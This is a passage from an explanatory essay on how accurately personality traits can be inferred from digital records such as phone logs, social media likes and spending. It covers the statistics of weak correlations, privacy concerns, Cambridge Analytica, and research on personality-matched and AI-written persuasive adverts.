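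Adding a different kind of record can raise the limit. Suppose that phone logs and bank records each have a limit of 0.45 and are related only through the trait. Averaging the two would raise the limit to 0.58. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because a person's job and family affect both records.

### How does a trait get from a person into a record?

The number of calls someone makes depends partly on extraversion, but also on whether their work involves calling customers, whether their friends prefer messages, and whether their mother lives nearby. A trait also shows up in many different acts. An agreeable person might lend a neighbour a drill, let another driver merge, or decide not to send an angry reply, and all of these might go unrecorded.

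The psychologist Egon Brunswik described this problem in the mid-twentieth century with his lens model. A judge can't see a trait directly and has to infer it from cues, which act as the lens. A cue's validity is how strongly it relates to the trait, and its utilisation is how much weight the judge gives it. A judge goes wrong by relying on a cue with no validity or ignoring a valid one. But even a judge who weights every cue perfectly will be inaccurate if all the cues are weak.

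For a linear prediction model, accuracy is the product of two correlations:

accuracy = (correlation of the trait with the best weighted sum of the cues) × (correlation of the model's predictions with that best sum)

If the best possible weights would give an accuracy of 0.40, and the model's predictions correlate at 0.90 with the predictions those weights would produce, the model's accuracy is 0.36. Perfecting the weights would add only 0.04. A more flexible model might find combinations of cues that a weighted sum misses, but it too needs cues that are related to the trait.

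David Funder's account of accurate judgement, published in 1995, divides the process into four steps, each of which has to succeed. Take someone who spends an evening consoling an upset friend by text message:

- **Relevance.** The person has to do something that reflects the trait, and consoling a friend does reflect agreeableness.
- **Availability.** The evidence has to reach the judge. The Munich app recorded the length of messages but not their content, so its models had no access to the kindness. A company that can read the messages does.
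- **Detection.** The judge has to notice the evidence. A model that only counts messages will miss it even if the full text is available.
- **Utilisation.** The judge has to interpret it correctly. A model might take a long late-night exchange as a sign of extraversion or anxiety.

Funder treated the steps as multiplicative, so a judgement fails if any one step fails. Better algorithms can improve only detection and utilisation. For agreeableness, the phone studies probably failed mostly at availability, while games often fail at relevance because players trying to win have few occasions to be kind.

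### Are narrow traits easier to predict?

Spending predicts materialism and self-control better than it predicts the Big Five. Gladstone and colleagues expected this because both traits are closely related to how people consume. Self-control is the more convincing case, because the materialism questionnaire itself asks about luxury and buying things. The researchers measured self-control with a single statement, "I am good at resisting temptation", and each Big Five trait with two. A one-statement measure usually contains more random error, yet predictions correlated with self-control at roughly 0.27, compared with an average of 0.15 for the Big Five. Better measurement is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

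Narrowness alone does not make a trait easier to predict from behaviour. In Stachl and colleagues' phone study, the models predicted only one facet of extraversion, sociableness (0.40), better than the whole trait (0.37). The average for all six facets was 0.28. No facet of conscientiousness beat the trait's 0.31, although love of order equalled it, and caution (0.20) and competence (0.19) were well below it. This may be partly because each facet score used about ten statements and each trait score about sixty, so the facet scores contain more random error. But sociableness had the same disadvantage, and presumably did better because people use phones to contact each other.

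A cue that predicts one facet of a trait well can predict the whole trait less well. Suppose, for example, that extraversion is the average of six facets that correlate with one another at 0.40, and that a call log correlates at 0.40 with sociableness. If the log is related to the other five facets only through sociableness, its correlation with each of them is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. Its correlation with extraversion as a whole is then (0.40 + 5 × 0.16) ÷ √(6 + 30 × 0.40) = 0.28. The Munich models reached 0.37, which suggests the logs also contained some separate evidence about the other facets.

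Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) compared broad and narrow traits in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, using 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with another player. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 a short profile, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5", and asked it to play each role. For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, they looked for the profile whose choices came closest to that person's.

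One study compared the Big Five with five traits from economics (altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) and five placebo traits, including a liking for the colour orange and the amount of milk someone takes in coffee. Agreeableness gave the best match of any single trait. With two or more traits per profile, the economic set did better, and four economic traits matched people slightly better than the full Big Five.

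This fits the argument about breadth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreeableness may combine parts of altruism, fairness and trust, which makes it useful when a profile can contain only one word, but separate traits can describe someone who is generous and trusts nobody. The study is weak evidence about personality, though, because none of the players took a personality test. The Big Five were only words in a prompt, so the comparison partly reflects what GPT-4.1 associates with those words. Even the best placebo trait improved the match considerably, because any profile that makes the model's choices vary gives the researchers more options for matching the players.

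Jackson and colleagues also tested whether profiles from the economic set could predict a game left out of the matching. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the same game. Using a randomly chosen person's decision as the prediction gave a ratio of 1.43, but that is a poor baseline because a typical choice is usually a better guess. If the choices followed a bell curve, always guessing the median would give a ratio of about 1.0, which is better than the profiles achieved. The actual choices are much less regular, so this figure is only rough, but it makes it unclear how much someone's play in several games reveals about their play in the next.

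### Are some traits easier to see?

Extraversion involves talking, going out and meeting people, whereas neuroticism is largely about feelings. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* shows this difference in people's reports of their daily lives. Differences between people accounted for 67% of the variation in neurotic experiences, but only 31% of the variation in neurotic behaviours. People who worried more on one occasion generally did so on others, but the outward signs of their worry were less consistent.

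Day-to-day inconsistency in behaviour should be a problem mainly for short records. If 31% of the variation in a daily behaviour is between people, two 30-day averages of it will correlate at about 0.93. A month of phone logs could therefore reveal neuroticism well if the logs included the right behaviours. Inference is more likely weak because a log looks much the same whether someone is lying awake worrying or watching films.

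If a trait's visibility in behaviour were fixed, the same traits should be easy or hard to predict from every data source. The table compares the sources covered earlier. For Dota 2, it ranks traits by the number of monthly features related to each, because the models' accuracy was too erratic to use for ranking.

| Record | Easiest traits | Hardest traits |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism |
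| Facebook posts | Openness, extraversion | Agreeableness, neuroticism |
| Social media studies pooled by Azucar and colleagues | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
| Spending of American savings-app users (Ramon and colleagues) | Conscientiousness, neuroticism | Agreeableness, openness |
| Munich phone logs | Extraversion | Agreeableness, neuroticism |
| Dota 2 statistics | Extraversion | Openness, conscientiousness |

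Extraversion is usually among the traits predicted best, and agreeableness among those predicted worst. The ranking of the other three varies, with openness and neuroticism swapping places between Facebook likes and the American spending records. The spending correlations are so low, though, that some of the order could be due to chance.

Which traits are easiest to infer therefore depends on how well the record suits the trait, as well as on the trait itself. Extraversion's good results may partly reflect researchers' choice to study social networks and phones, which are made for communication. Studying diaries, browser histories or kitchen cupboards might produce a different ranking.

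### Why do questionnaires and laboratory tasks barely agree?

Laboratory tasks agree only weakly with questionnaires, even though they avoid many of the problems with everyday records. In a task, everyone faces the same situation, nobody else's behaviour gets mixed in, and the researcher chooses a task meant to show the characteristic. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) reports average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. This suggests that uncontrolled situations are not the main obstacle.

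One reason is that many tasks do not distinguish well between people. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word "green" appears in red. Psychologists value the task because nearly everyone shows the effect. But if everyone slows by a similar amount, researchers can learn little about an individual from it.

In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave seven well-known tasks to three groups of students, 154 people in total, and repeated the tasks about three weeks later. The main measures had reliabilities from 0 to 0.82, most of them below 0.7. An impulsivity questionnaire taken by the same students had reliabilities from 0.70 to 0.91.

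Some tasks had low reliability because people differed too little from one another, even when the measurement was fairly precise. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. The typical error in measuring how much the surrounding arrows slowed someone down was only 15 milliseconds. But the reliability in the first group was 0.40, which implies that people's true scores had a standard deviation of only about 12 milliseconds, less than the typical error.

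Low reliability can't explain all of the disagreement. With reliabilities of 0.40 for a task and 0.80 for a questionnaire, the highest possible correlation is √(0.40 × 0.80) = 0.57, far above 0.20. Dang and colleagues also note that some reliable tasks agree poorly with questionnaires, and that correcting for unreliability does not always help.

One explanation is that tasks and questionnaires measure different things. Tasks usually show how well people can do when they try, while questionnaires record what people say they usually do. For example, people with manipulative or callous personalities describe themselves as having little empathy but do no worse than others on reliable tests of it. They apparently can empathise but often don't. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reaches a similar conclusion about self-control and identifies six main ways in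 which ratings and tasks differ.

Scores on tasks supposed to measure the same characteristic also correlate weakly. Hedge and colleagues compared four tasks that psychologists use to study impulse control. Only one correlation between different tasks was significant, and several others were still weak or negative after correcting for unreliability. A purchase or a move in a game is unlikely to reveal a single tendency to control impulses if tasks designed for that purpose don't.

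Competitive games, like laboratory tasks, have rules that push people towards similar behaviour, and everybody is trying to do well. Phone logs and bank records are closer to typical behaviour, which may be why phone logs, at least, predict some traits better than most tasks do.

### Why are age and sex easier to infer?

Given the Facebook likes of one man and one woman, a model identified which was which 93% of the time. If its predictions follow a bell curve for each sex, this accuracy corresponds to a correlation with sex of about 0.7, compared with 0.40 for extraversion. People report their age and sex with almost no error, but this explains little of the gap. If the extraversion scores had a reliability of 0.75, removing their random error would raise the correlation only from 0.40 to 0.46.

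Age and sex affect behaviour partly through how others treat people. Schools, employers, pension schemes and advertisers treat people differently according to age, clothing shops and sports leagues do so according to sex, and friends and families have their own expectations. As a result, many different behaviours shift together with age or sex. Few institutions sort people by agreeableness, so an agreeable person and a disagreeable one of the same age may shop in the same places, hold similar jobs and use the same apps.

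The averaging formula shows how much this helps. If acts correlate at 0.20 with sex and 0.08 with one another, sex accounts for half of the correlation between acts, since 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. The average of many acts can then correlate with sex at up to 0.20 ÷ √0.08 = 0.71, compared with 0.45 in the earlier example. Each act is still only weakly related to sex, but the limit is higher because the acts have less in common that is unrelated to sex.

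This advantage also depends on what kind of behaviour is recorded. Dota 2 gives men and women the same characters, rules and goals, and models inferred sex much less successfully from the game's statistics than from Facebook likes.

### Could better data and models raise the limit?

Some of the apparent limits on measuring people through behaviour came from how tasks were designed and how their data were analysed. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions of standard tasks that gave reliable estimates of individual differences in under 100 trials. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports that a set of tasks looked unreliable under traditional statistics, but almost all of them showed good to excellent reliability under a model that separated stable differences between people from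 trial-by-trial noise.

For digital records, however, more reliable measures would not help much, because people's phone habits and writing are already fairly stable. To raise the limit of *r* ÷ √*c*, researchers need acts that are more closely related to the trait, or a way to remove whatever else the acts have in common.

Recording the situation could reduce the correlation between acts. If the data identified which calls were part of someone's job, a model would not count a receptionist's work calls as sociability. In the worked example, reducing the correlation between acts from 0.05 to 0.03 without losing information about the trait would raise the limit from 0.45 to 0.58. The results for artificial players in the shooter game support this idea, since estimates of their skill improved when the record included the options they had turned down. The content of messages could also help,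 by supplying acts that are more relevant to agreeableness and neuroticism.

The results with real people are mixed. Azucar and colleagues found that predictions from social media were more accurate when studies combined several kinds of footprint and added demographics. But Tovanich and colleagues still found the Big Five hard to infer when they used richer spending features. In the Munich study, location data contributed far less than records of communication and app use. Jackson and colleagues estimate that even the best set of traits could probably remove at most a quarter of the remaining error in matching people's play, although that estimate relies on a single machine-learning method.

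In a good test, researchers would collect several kinds of record from the same large group, along with long questionnaires and ratings by friends. They would fit models on samples of increasing size and test them on people from another place and a later year. If accuracy kept rising with the number of people, the models would still be learning to use the cues. If it levelled off but rose again when the researchers added message content or details of the situation, the original records would have lacked the right evidence. If new data improved agreement with friends' ratings but not with self-reports, the questionnaires would account for more of the weak accuracy.

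The comparison should also be among people of the same age and sex, so that better guesses about demographics aren't mistaken for better judgements of personality. If records of ordinary behaviour gave a correlation of 0.6 or more under those conditions, without asking people about themselves, that would show that the present limit is mostly technical. If 100,000 people's messages, purchases and phone logs still gave a correlation of about 0.4, better algorithms would probably improve the predictions very little.

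## What does a correlation of 0.3 say about one person?

A correlation of 0.3 reveals little about one person, but it can be valuable to someone who makes decisions about thousands of people. The calculations below explain most of this difference. They assume that questionnaire scores and predictions both follow bell curves, and they treat the questionnaire score as the person's true trait level.

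### From a correlation to a chance of being right

Suppose a model predicts that someone is more conscientious than the median person. The chance that this is true is

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. At *r* = 0.3, this gives 0.5 + 0.305 ÷ 3.142 = 0.597, or about 60%.

The formula can be derived by drawing the two scores as two directions on a sheet of paper, separated by an angle whose cosine is *r*, and each person as a point in a round cloud. A person is above the median on a score if their point lies on the positive side of the line through the cloud's centre at right angles to that score's direction. People who are above the median on one score and below it on the other fall in two opposite wedges between these lines, each as wide as the angle between the directions. At *r* = 0.3 that angle is 72.5 degrees, so the wedges hold 72.5 ÷ 180, or 40%, of the people.

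*Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (Dunlap, 1994) applied the idea to pairs of people. The result is the probability that two randomly chosen people rank in the same order on both scores (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019). The number is the same because the differences between two people's scores also follow bell curves, centred on zero, with the same correlation.

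| Correlation | Variance explained | Reduction in uncertainty about one person | Predicted above the median and truly above it | Predicted in the top tenth and truly in it | True average of the predicted top tenth, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 2% | 1% | 55% | 15% | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 5% | 60% | 22% | 0.53 |
| 0.40 | 16% | 8% | 63% | 27% | 0.70 |
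| 0.50 | 25% | 13% | 67% | 32% | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 29% | 75% | 47% | 1.23 |

The row for 0.15 matches the spending models, and the rows for 0.30 and 0.40 cover most results from Facebook. The last two rows are for comparison. *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) gives 0.50 as a common correlation between self-reports and ratings by people who know the person well, and 0.70 as roughly the average correlation between different neuroticism questionnaires.

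A prediction that correlates with a trait at *r* reduces the standard deviation of one person's plausible scores by a fraction of 1 − √(1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.3, the standard deviation falls from 1 to √0.91 ≈ 0.95, or by about 5%.

Predictions near the middle are even less informative than the table suggests. Gardner and Neufeld, in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, divided predicted and actual scores into tenths. At a correlation of 0.3, someone predicted to be in the fifth tenth has a 10% chance of being there, the same as by guessing. Mõttus used thirds, which are closer to the "low, medium, high" labels in many studies. At 0.3, a "high" or "low" label is right about 46% of the time and a "medium" label about 35%, compared with 33% for guessing. "Medium" labels are wrong more often because the person's actual score can be either higher or lower.

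Even good questionnaires produce unreliable labels. Mõttus calculates that about one person in four would land in a different third if they retook a well-established test two weeks later, but only 0.6% of high or low scorers would switch to the opposite extreme. If a trait is predicted with a correlation of 0.3, about 22% of people labelled "high" are in the lowest third.

### Judging one applicant

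Suppose an employer has a model that predicts conscientiousness at *r* = 0.3, about what researchers have achieved with likes and phone logs. The employer runs it on an applicant, Maria, and it predicts higher conscientiousness for her than for 90% of people. Her prediction is therefore 1.28 standard deviations above the average prediction.

The best estimate of her true position is much less impressive. It is 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38 standard deviations above the mean, which is around the 65th percentile. The 95% range around this estimate runs from the 7th percentile to the 99th. Without the model, the range would have been from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. There is a 34% chance that Maria is less conscientious than average, and only a 17% chance that she is in the top tenth. (The table's 22% is higher because it includes people with more extreme predictions than hers.)

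The employer presumably wants to know how well Maria would do the job, but conscientiousness correlates with job performance at only about 0.25, according to Mõttus. If the model's predictions relate to performance only through conscientiousness, their correlation with performance is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. A prediction of above-average performance would then be right about 52% of the time.

The estimate of 0.075 depends on that assumption, which may be wrong because the model may also have picked up something else that affects performance, such as age or education. Novikov and colleagues discuss an analysis in which a stand-in for a trait correlated with it at 0.95, yet the two could still differ by up to 0.29 in their correlation with some outcome. When the correlation is only 0.3, the difference could be much larger. The model's correlation with performance could therefore be higher or lower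 than 0.075, and the employer can find out only by testing the model against actual performance.

### Picking 100,000 people out of a million

Now suppose an advertiser uses the same model to sell a budgeting app that appeals to very conscientious people. The advertiser has records for a million people, 100,000 of whom are in the top tenth for conscientiousness, and can afford to show the advert to 100,000 people.

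If the advertiser picks 100,000 people at random, it will reach about 10,000 of the people it wants. If it picks the 100,000 with the highest predictions, it will reach about 21,600. The predictions are still a very poor way to judge individuals, because about 78,400 of those picks are wrong and the advertiser misses about 78,400 of the people it was looking for.

Using such a model to target adverts can still be profitable. Suppose each advert costs 1p to show, and people in the top tenth for the trait bring in 8p each on average while everyone else brings in nothing. Showing the advert to 100,000 people chosen at random costs £1,000 and earns £800, a loss of £200. Showing it to 100,000 people chosen by the model costs the same but earns £1,728, a profit of £728. The model can therefore be worth using without being right about most of the people it selects. The example assumes that people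 respond better to adverts matched to their personality, which is a separate question.

The advertiser also faces much less uncertainty than Maria's employer. If the errors for different people are independent, chance would usually move the total of 21,600 by no more than about 260 either way. The employer is judging only one applicant and doesn't know the size or direction of the error.

An employer that hires thousands of people is more like the advertiser. Suppose it fills 3,000 jobs from 9,000 applicants, and the model's predictions correlate with performance at 0.075. Choosing at random would bring in about 1,000 applicants from the top third for performance, while choosing the 3,000 with the highest predictions would bring in about 1,090. The employer might be pleased with the extra 90, but for each applicant the decision was barely better than choosing at random.

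Choosing only people with very high predictions is of limited help. Mõttus uses the questionnaire correlation of 0.25 to calculate the results for an employer who wants the top quarter of performers. If the employer keeps the more conscientious half of the applicants, 31% of those kept are top performers. Keeping only the most conscientious 5% raises this to 44% but excludes 91% of the top performers.

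### Is 0.3 small?

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a correlation of 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large, and reportedly regretted it. Funder and Ozer (2019) argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that his labels are too strict. They propose calling 0.20 medium and 0.30 large, and suspect that most correlations of 0.40 or more in psychology are gross overestimates.

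A correlation of 0.3 is higher than most in social and personality psychology. One review of 708 pooled correlations from these fields found an average of 0.19, and only a quarter were above 0.29. Outside psychology, the effect of painkillers such as ibuprofen on pain is equivalent to a correlation of 0.14, and the correlation between being male and weighing more is 0.26.

Funder and Ozer also object to squaring correlations to make them look small. If you toss a five-cent coin and a ten-cent coin and keep each one that lands heads, the five-cent coin's result correlates with the payoff at 0.45 and the ten-cent coin's at 0.89. Squaring these gives 20% and 80%, which suggests that the ten-cent coin matters four times as much, although it is worth only twice as much.

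This is a good argument about averages, but the two sides of the debate are partly answering different questions. If one group's predictions are a standard deviation higher than another's, its true scores will be 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, not 0.09. The advertiser's gain depends on this difference in averages. The uncertainty about Maria depends on √(1 − *r*²), and therefore on the squared correlation.

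One of Funder and Ozer's illustrations overstates how well a correlation of 0.30 predicts personality. In the standard table they use, that correlation corresponds to 65 correct predictions out of 100. This is right if both variables have only two values, such as treated or untreated and alive or dead, but with continuous scores divided at the median, the number is 60. Funder and Ozer acknowledge the discrepancy in a footnote, and Mõttus notes that even popular textbooks get this wrong.

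A more basic problem with comparing 0.3 to other research findings is that most of those correlations describe how strongly one thing affects or accompanies another, while a personality prediction is supposed to measure the trait itself. An outcome such as pain has many causes, so we shouldn't expect any single cause to explain most of it. For a measure, though, 0.3 is low, even if it compares well with the average finding in social psychology. A bathroom scale whose readings correlated at 0.3 with people's weight would be useless.

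A better reason to take weak estimates seriously is that personality traits predict important outcomes. *The Power of Personality* (Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues, 2007) used studies that followed people over time to compare traits with socioeconomic status and cognitive ability as predictors of mortality, divorce and occupational success. According to Funder and Ozer's summary, the effects of personality were as large as those of the other two. But nearly all of the correlations with mortality were below 0.10. If a trait correlates with mortality at 0.10, an estimate of the trait with an accuracy of 0.3 would correlate with mortality at only about 0.03, again assuming that the estimate is related to mortality only through the trait.

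Even a correlation of 0.03 can matter on a large scale. Funder and Ozer cite a calculation that a correlation of that size between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack meant 85 fewer attacks among 10,845 people. Downey points out in *What size is that correlation?* that very small correlations can also have large effects if someone makes many decisions and the results accumulate.

### When do small gains add up?

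In the best-known example, the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated in 1985 that a baseball player's skill has a correlation of only about 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat. But a regular player bats about 550 times in a season. If skill is the only thing those turns have in common, the formula for averaging many acts gives a correlation of about 0.80 between skill and the season's results.

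That condition is hard to meet. In Abelson's example, any two turns at bat correlate at about 0.003. If they correlated at 0.01, perhaps because a player always bats in the same stadium, the season's figure would be 0.52 instead of 0.80. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, a statistical analysis published in 2026, argues that psychological research is unlikely to meet Abelson's assumptions and that small departures from them can make a large difference. Effects may even be smaller in the long term than on one occasion.

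Other critics object to how researchers use the argument. *Small Effects*, a 2022 paper by Götz and others, argued that complex psychological phenomena probably have many causes, each with a small effect. *Not all effects are indispensable* found that 31 of 48 citations of *Small Effects* used it to justify an effect's importance, and that none of the citing articles considered the arguments against. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* asks for evidence, or at least reasoning that could be proved wrong. Sauer and Drummond, in *Boundary conditions for the practical importance of small effects in long runs*, accept that small effects can matter but warn against extrapolating too far and caution that a measure may not capture what it is supposed to.

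The gains from personality predictions can add up across people, because the error differs from person to person, but not across repeated predictions about one person, whose error stays much the same. In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on photographs from 12,447 volunteers and reached an average correlation of 0.24. Different photographs of the same person got similar scores, and 79% to 88% of the variation in scores was between people. But using more photographs of someone did not make the prediction more accurate, so a network that misjudges a person from one photograph will probably misjudge them from the next.

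Reusing the same prediction can therefore hurt the person it describes. Suppose Maria is more conscientious than the median and applies to ten employers that reject anyone predicted to be below it. If all ten buy the same prediction from one company, the chance that they all reject her is about 40%. If they each used a different model, and the models' errors were independent, the chance would be below one in a thousand.

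### What does a confident label hide?

A report that places Maria in "the 90th percentile for conscientiousness" is misleading even if the model's arithmetic is correct. Her predicted score is higher than 90% of predicted scores, but the best estimate of her actual conscientiousness is the 65th percentile.

Taking such labels literally can be worse than having no model. If a company stretches its predictions until they vary as much as real scores do, the typical error (the root mean square) is √(2 × (1 − *r*)) standard deviations. At *r* = 0.3 this is 1.18, compared with 1.00 for calling everyone average. Stretched predictions are more accurate than calling everyone average only when *r* is above 0.5. Kachur and colleagues measured errors on standardised scores, which are stretched in this way, and got root mean square errors of 1.13 to 1.31. Their networks did better than the random predictions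 they used for comparison, but worse than calling everyone average would have done.

The correlation in an advertisement for such a product may also measure the wrong thing. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested language models that had detailed information about real people and answered questions on their behalf. The correlations were only modest when calculated across people for each question, which measures whether the model can predict who would give higher answers. An earlier study reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. A model can score well on that measure by predicting that most people prefer honesty to fraud, without any information about Maria.

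A single overall correlation also doesn't show which people the model works for. A figure of 0.3 could be an average of about 0.45 for people with long records and 0.15 for people with short ones. *Personality psychology is getting personal* (2026) argues more generally that methods based on whole populations are often inadequate for drawing conclusions about one individual. Marengo and Montag concluded that predictions from Facebook and smartphone data were not yet good enough to use on individuals, though they thought more data and better analysis might change this.

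### What does weak accuracy mean for privacy?

*Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) argues that how well models can predict attributes like political ideology should inform how much people worry about digital privacy. This makes sense if the worry is that a secret will get out. Running a model with *r* = 0.3 on Maria's records reveals very little about how she would answer a personality questionnaire, so in that sense her privacy is mostly intact.

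Beyond the concern about secrecy, *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023) says that drawing intimate conclusions from innocuous data can itself be an intrusion, especially when people don't know about it or cannot object. On this view, trying to infer someone's traits can be wrong even if the guess is inaccurate, much as opening someone's letters is wrong even if the handwriting is illegible.

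Low accuracy also means that more people are harmed because of a trait they don't have. Suppose a landlord wants to avoid anxious tenants and rejects the tenth of applicants with the highest predicted neuroticism. At *r* = 0.3, 78 of every 100 people rejected are not in the most neurotic tenth, and about 29 are less neurotic than average. They probably never see the prediction, so they can't correct it. Improving accuracy would not solve the problem, because with a more accurate model the landlord would wrongly reject fewer people but identify more of the anxious ones.

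Records that predict personality only weakly can still reveal other sensitive facts. Facebook likes predicted agreeableness at 0.30, but a model using the same likes could also pick out the gay man from a pair of one gay and one straight man 88% of the time. Someone could use that model to flag the 4.3% of men with the highest scores, the same share as were gay in the sample. If the scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, about 40% of the flagged men would be gay, roughly nine times the rate among men picked at random. By comparison, when a trait is predicted at 0.3, the people with the top tenth of predicted scores are only about twice as likely as people picked at random to be in the true top tenth.

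Most of the flagged men would still be straight, but in a country that punishes homosexuality, being flagged could endanger any of them, gay or straight. Removing the obvious clues may not help much. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* warns that even if a platform deletes "Gay Pride" as a targeting category and removes likes for a related campaign from its data, its algorithms may learn to reach the same people through other likes.

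## Can such weak inferences still do harm?

A weak estimate of someone's personality can do harm in two main ways. A company or political campaign might use it to choose messages for millions of people, so even a tiny advantage adds up. Or an employer might use it to judge one applicant, who suffers if it is wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on persuasion, but there are few public tests of the tools used to judge individuals.

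### Do adverts matched to inferred personality sell more?

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find the likes whose fans were, on average, the most and least extraverted, and did the same for openness. For example, liking "Stargate" or "Computers" marked someone as an introvert, and liking "Making People Laugh" marked someone as an extravert. This method is cruder than the models described earlier because it classifies each person by a single like.

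The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women over a week. Some introverts and extraverts saw adverts written for their own personality type, while others saw adverts written for the opposite type. The second campaign advertised a crossword app to 84,176 people high or low in openness. The table gives purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

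| Audience | Matched advert | Mismatched advert |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (purchases) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (purchases) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (installations) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (installations) | 478 | 537 |

Overall, women who saw a matched beauty advert were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. That is about 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10, or one extra sale for every 19,000 women reached. The difference would still matter to the retailer, because it spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matched adverts and £13 with mismatched ones.

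Most of the benefit of matching in the first campaign came from introverts, and the difference among extraverts was not statistically significant on its own. In the second campaign, people high in openness were slightly more likely to install the app after seeing the advert that didn't match their personality, though this could easily be chance. Matching did not change how many women clicked on the beauty adverts, but it did change how many bought something.

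Most advertisers are choosing between a matched advert and an ordinary one, and comparing matched with mismatched adverts also does not show which of those works better. A third campaign tested this with a puzzle game whose likely players were rather introverted. A calm advert ("Phew! Hard day?") brought 374 installations per 100,000 people, compared with 324 for the company's usual excitable one. But the main comparison did not include extraverts, who might have preferred the calm advert too. Matz and colleagues report further evidence that the calm advert's general appeal does not explain the whole difference.

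### Did the matched adverts reach different people?

*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) objects that Facebook had not assigned people to the adverts at random. An advertiser chooses the audience, but the platform's algorithm decides who within it sees each advert, and it favours people it predicts will respond. Suppose the introverted audience includes both students and well-paid professionals. If the algorithm learns that professionals respond to the calm advert, it will show it to them more often. The calm advert will then sell more because its viewers have more money, even if personality makes no difference.

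Facebook did not split the audiences evenly. According to the published figures, 18,210 people low in openness saw the matched crossword advert and only 8,926 saw the mismatched advert. The two groups may still have been comparable, but nobody outside Facebook could check.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithms were "highly unlikely" to explain the effects. Their results held up after they controlled for age and, in the crossword campaign, sex. These controls only partly answer the objection, because a platform can sort people by many things that an advertiser never sees. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) reports that even the platforms' own tools for comparing two adverts send them to different mixes of users.

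Even with random assignment, if fans of "Stargate" and fans of "Making People Laugh" responded to different adverts, personality might not be the reason, because the two groups differ in more than extraversion. Anyone who cites the study as evidence for psychological targeting needs to know why an advert works, even though the retailer doesn't.

### What could Cambridge Analytica do?

Much of the public fear of personality targeting comes from Cambridge Analytica, the brand name of the British political consultancy SCL. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, and the app also collected their friends' data, which brought the total to as many as 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used Facebook likes to model people's traits, and his company supplied SCL with data on roughly 30 million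 American voters.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, seized SCL's computers and tried to reconstruct what the company had done. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) said that SCL had mostly used well-known methods with widely available software. SCL appears to have exaggerated when it advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. Its models had some success with the people whose data it had used to build them, but their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public.

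That judgement is consistent with the overfitting described earlier, but the ICO did not publish an accuracy figure or measure whether the adverts changed any votes. It could not establish which of Kogan's data, if any, a particular campaign had used, but it concluded that his data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum because the data SCL received covered American voters.

The best-documented harm is the misuse of data, which did not depend on the predictions being accurate. Millions of people had their information collected because a friend took a quiz. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and SCL's director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running a company for seven years.

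### Do AI-written messages work better when they fit the reader?

Personality targeting used to require someone to write a different message for each kind of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used the language models behind early versions of ChatGPT to write the messages. The prompts could be as short as a request for an iPhone advert for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, they tested 33 effects of fitting messages to personality, political views or moral values, and 20 were significant. People generally preferred messages that fitted their openness or extraversion, but fitting messages to agreeableness never helped.

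The adverts had weaker effects on how much people were willing to spend than on their opinions of the adverts. In the last experiment, people who saw an advert for a weekend in Rome that fitted their most distinctive trait were willing to spend $117 more than people who saw a generic one. The equivalent effect for trainers was not significant. Nobody bought anything, so it's unclear how much more people would really spend.

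Political adverts show a similar pattern. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated adverts that matched their personality as more persuasive, but it did not measure votes or donations. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched adverts kept an advantage even when people were warned about the targeting. Matz and colleagues likewise found no significant change when they told participants that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities.

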